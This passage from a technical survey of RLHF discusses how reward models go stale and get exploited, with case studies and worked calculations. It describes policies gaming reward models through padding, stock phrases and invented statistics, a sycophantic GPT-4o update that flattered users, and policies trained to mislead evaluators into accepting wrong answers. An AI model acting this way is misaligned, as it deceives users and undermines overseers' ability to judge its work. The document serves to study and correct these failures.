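Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe very different practices. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For successive versions, the team collected new human comparisons, refitted the reward models to the growing dataset and trained a new policy, starting again from Llama 3.1.

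The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters.

| Reward model fitted to data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
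| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model did no better than chance on comparisons made a month later. Refitting restored the accuracy each time, with little or no loss on the older batches. The comparisons are real judgements of a product in use, so they are valuable evidence that a frozen reward model goes out of date. But between batches the product gained new features and the conversations changed along with the policy, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to policy training.

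The reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so the team collected extra comparisons targeting this bias and added suitable examples to the policy's other training data. On a hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Refitting the reward model regularly didn't prevent overoptimisation between refits. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in a week-long test with real users, one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far. They measure success by engagement rather than answer quality, so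 a reward model that tracks engagement well may still encourage replies that don't benefit users.

In their experiments, reward models trained on one person's label per pair did about as well as those trained only on pairs where three people agreed, with accuracies of 71.0% and 70.9% on a test set of unanimous judgements. A labelling budget for training may therefore be better spent on labelling three pairs once than one pair three times. Agreement mattered much more for testing, because noise in single labels hid most of the improvement.

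*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its reward model favoured long answers, and that attempts to remove this bias before training often failed to stop the policy from exploiting it. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model as soon as they saw the policy gaining reward from length alone.

By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses no new human labels. Its policy trains on its own answers, but a publicly available reward model supplies all the scores, with a penalty for length.

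*CARE* (2026) calls fresh human feedback the standard remedy for an exploited reward model, but also "costly and slow". It instead uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and updates them as the policy finds loopholes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps a preference reward model and has a language model write new penalties during training for tricks it finds in the policy's answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of what its agents do during training. The developers use these audits to repair the training tasks. They also remove the reward from confirmed cases of cheating, which stayed below 2% of attempts.

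A developer who can collect only a few trusted judgements also has to decide when to use them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested random audits that fined a policy for bad answers its reward model had missed. Frequent audits with small fines improved the answers, while rare audits with large fines made almost no difference, even though the expected fine was the same. These audits changed the rewards without refitting the reward model, but the result suggests that trusted judgements are more useful when spread through training than when saved for a few large checks.

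## Which errors remain even when the reward model is updated?

Refitting a reward model lowers the scores of answers that people liked less than it predicted. Refitting may not correct the scores of overrated answers that nobody has compared yet, and further training can make those answers common instead. Other errors remain no matter how many new comparisons are collected, because the people judging the answers make the same mistake, have changed their minds, or have come to like whatever the policy writes.

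### Exploits that change after a repair

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies two tasks whose answers no program can check. In the first, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was fitted to people's preferences between stories. The team trained each policy for 200 steps and measured quality with separate benchmarks, in which a language model graded simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

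When the reward model was used alone, its scores kept rising while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

To address this, the team added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits among those that scored above the average for their prompt. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, such as one for asking several questions in one reply. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty is removed once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

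| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, so its grades might have favoured policies that avoided the habits its penalties targeted. The team therefore had two other models regrade the counselling sessions, though not the stories, and the gap late in training was at least as large as under the original grader.

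The team also used the penalties to try to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a preferred reply that triggered none of the penalties and a rejected reply that triggered at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on it went through the same rise and fall.

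Baldo and colleagues report that most exploits of the new reward model differed from the old ones. Some recurred, including stacked questions and long explanations of why a topic matters. One new exploit was a reply so short it seemed dismissive, such as "Night." The added pairs may have caused this, since many of their penalties were for padding.

Repairing one error can make another more common, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose flattery, invented statistics and needless lists each appear in one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers. None of them improves an answer, but the reward model overrates them by 5, 4.5 and 4 points respectively. The table gives the ideal policy's output at β = 0.5, assuming that training restarts from the same starting policy after each repair.

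| Errors repaired | Flattery | Invented statistics | Needless lists | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Flattery | 0.005% | 38% | 14% | 47% |
| Flattery and invented statistics | 0.008% | 0.008% | 23% | 77% |

When a refit stops the reward model from overrating flattery, the share of answers with invented statistics doubles, even though the reward model's score for them hasn't changed. Each refit still helps, because ordinary answers also become more common. A new exploit after a refit therefore doesn't mean that the refit failed. More comparisons can correct errors like these, as long as people keep judging the latest policy's answers.

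The counselling experiment is weak evidence about that kind of continual relabelling, because the team refitted the reward model only once and no psychologist judged the new pairs. A language model decided which replies triggered a penalty, and the preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. If the old model overrated a habit and the penalties missed it, replies with that habit could enter the new training data as preferred examples.

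### Mistakes that the judges share

New labels move a reward model's scores towards what the judges prefer, which is not always the better answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer that agrees with their false belief to one that corrects it. A reward model that starts by scoring the two equally will learn to score the agreeable answer higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85 points. The standard error of this difference is about 0.7 with ten comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

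Random mistakes are less harmful. If three quarters of people prefer A to B, swapping 23% of the labels at random halves A's fitted lead, but A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted training labels and found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal. Accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, probably because it depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much. With half the labels corrupted, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers worked no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

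OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT had an error of the shared kind. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic GPT‑4o update that combined several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift. The ratings are therefore one likely contributor among several, and the post reports no experiment that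 isolates their effect. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Like training on user ratings, a test before release that asks users what they like can't reveal a mistake that users share. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good on their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, and OpenAI said it was adding one.

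A test is an external check if its result doesn't depend on whether the user liked the answer. For example, a tester could ask the same factual question while posing as people with opposite beliefs, and see whether the answer changes.

### Can training make judges worse?

A policy might also learn to write wrong answers that people find harder to recognise as wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the questions, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

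RLHF made people approve the policy's answers more often, but the answers were rarely more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, only for problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
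| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The two simple tests stood in for human judgement because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average. The trained policy's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an error that was easier to find.

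A later critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious problems in the code for the question task. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward plausible arguments but not check them. The policy saw only a short opening part, which lacked the information needed to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, it could learn to sound right but not to be right. The critique also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short.

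The critique repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. It also used a newer language model, prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When the newer model was kept but the passages were cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be its only cause.

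The ICLR Blogposts team reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues still showed that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies. But their results give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about.

If evaluators accept most of the wrong answers, collecting more labels from them won't help. Labels from better-informed judges might, such as people with more time, access to sources, or a program that runs the full set of tests. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) proposes estimating how much each label affected the reward model, so that developers can find biased labels. It also demonstrates, on a small scale, how these estimates can be used to bring labellers' judgements closer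 to those of experts.

### Preferences that change

Labels can become outdated when people's preferences change. Suppose 1,000 old comparisons favour concise answers over detailed ones by three to one. Preferences then reverse, and 200 new comparisons favour detailed answers by three to one. A reward model fitted to all 1,200 comparisons still predicts that the concise answer will win 67% of the time, although the true figure is now 25%. It would take 1,000 new comparisons in total to bring the prediction down to 50%. Pooling all the comparisons worked best in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but their simulated judge's preferences never changed.

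Discarding the old comparisons would correct this prediction immediately but make others worse. Suppose the old data also included 1,000 comparisons showing that 55% of people prefer a formal tone, and that this preference hasn't changed. A model fitted to only 50 new comparisons on tone would rank the two tones in the wrong order about a fifth of the time.

A compromise is to give old comparisons less weight, as Elo does. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and adapts DPO to match. In one version, each comparison loses 5% of its weight per time step, so it counts half as much after about 14 steps. The researchers simulated a change in preferences by labelling older pairs with one reward model and newer pairs with another. When the change was recent and affected most of the labels, ordinary DPO was up to 20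 percentage points less accurate than the discounted version. When nothing changed, the two did equally well. For one dataset, however, the researchers set the discount using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't usually know.

Discounting by age still treats every preference as equally likely to be out of date. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to forget only the preferences that have changed. Their system chooses one of four existing responses for each user and then receives that user's rating. Like the one-pass update of Li and colleagues, it records how much it has learned about each combination of features. When its prediction error is larger than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that response and more likely to try alternatives.

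The test used real ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated changes that completely reversed some users' ratings. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Half of users reversed | Three quarters reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| Frozen model | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Updated model | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Updated model with selective forgetting | 0.641 | 0.667 |

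When three quarters of users had their preferences reversed, the frozen model did worse than choosing at random. With half of users reversed, the best method that forgot everything beyond a fixed age scored only 0.560. With no reversals, selective forgetting scored almost the same as ordinary updating (0.681 against 0.684). These results concern choosing between finished responses, so they don't show how a policy trained on such a model would behave. Complete reversals are also much more drastic than most real changes of mind.

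Real changes are harder to interpret. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. When shown the same comparison again, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. In three of four cases, models trained on one session's answers became less accurate over time for the least consistent group.

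Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, or they might have been tired. A developer should follow the change only in the first case, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue for also asking people for their reasons.

It can even be unclear whether preferences have changed at all. Nie and colleagues saw accuracy drop on later batches of comparisons, but this could have happened because people started talking about new topics while their preferences stayed the same.

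### When the policy influences its judges

People who use a policy every day may come to like its habits. If they also label its answers, they will favour those habits, and the next policy will have more of them.

Suppose 52% of people initially prefer answers with bullet points to plain paragraphs, and the starting policy uses each format half the time. Suppose also that seeing only bullet points would raise their lead in the Bradley-Terry model by 1.5 points, seeing only paragraphs would lower it by 1.5, and mixtures would have effects in between. With β at 0.5, the first trained policy uses bullet points in 54% of its answers. If the developer refits the reward model to new labels and retrains from the starting policy each time, the share rises to 60%, 68%, 78% and 86% in the next four rounds, and eventually settles at 94%. By then, 80% of people prefer bullet points. If only 48% had preferred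 them at the start, the same process would have ended with 80% preferring paragraphs.

Each refit in this example accurately matches what people prefer at the time, so more comparisons from the same people would only confirm it. Whether the result counts as an error depends on whether the developer should serve people's earlier preferences or their current ones.

The strength of this effect in real RLHF is unknown. In the closest experiments, researchers rather than a policy influenced people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the labelling interface and to labellers' training systematically shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. In another experiment, Wu secretly reversed people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who don't notice such a reversal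 may not hold their original preference firmly. That makes influence by a policy plausible, but neither experiment followed people through repeated rounds of training and labelling.

A developer could look for this effect by having regular users and people who have never used the policy judge the same answers. A difference between the groups would suggest the effect but not prove it, because people who choose to use a product may have had different tastes from the start. Randomly assigning access to the new policy would address that problem.

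### Finding out which error it is

These errors have different remedies, so a developer needs to know why a score is wrong before paying for more labels. The table also includes the earlier problem of preferences, such as cycles, that no single set of scores can express.

| Source of the error | Check that could reveal it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has compared this kind of answer | The original judges compare the current policy's answers | More comparisons, continuing after each refit |
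| The judges share a mistake | Experts, or judges with more time and information, compare the same answers | Better-informed judges, or an external check such as running a program |
| Preferences have changed | The same people judge some old pairs again | New comparisons, and a model that allows scores to change over time |
| The policy has influenced the judges | People without access to the policy judge the same answers | An external check using those people's judgements |
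| No set of scores fits the preferences | Predictions stay wrong for pairs with plenty of comparisons | A different model class, such as a pairwise preference model |

An overrated answer may have more than one of these problems. Correcting its score may not be enough, since some of Wolf and colleagues' policies did not recover even with a new reward model.

Some of these checks need few comparisons. Ten would almost always be enough to expose the overrated flattery described earlier. There is a 99% chance that the flattering answers would lose at least two of the ten. If they really had the 99% win rate that the reward model predicts, that chance would be 0.4%.

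Gradual changes take more work to detect. If 75% of people used to prefer an answer and 65% do now, a developer needs about 160 new judgements of that pair for an 80% chance of noticing the change. Some of the disagreement will also be noise. Keswani and colleagues showed people some of the same comparisons more than once, both within a session and across sessions. Few people revise their moral views within a few minutes, so changes within a session give a rough measure of noise. If answers change more often between sessions than within them, noise of that kind doesn't explain all the changes between sessions.
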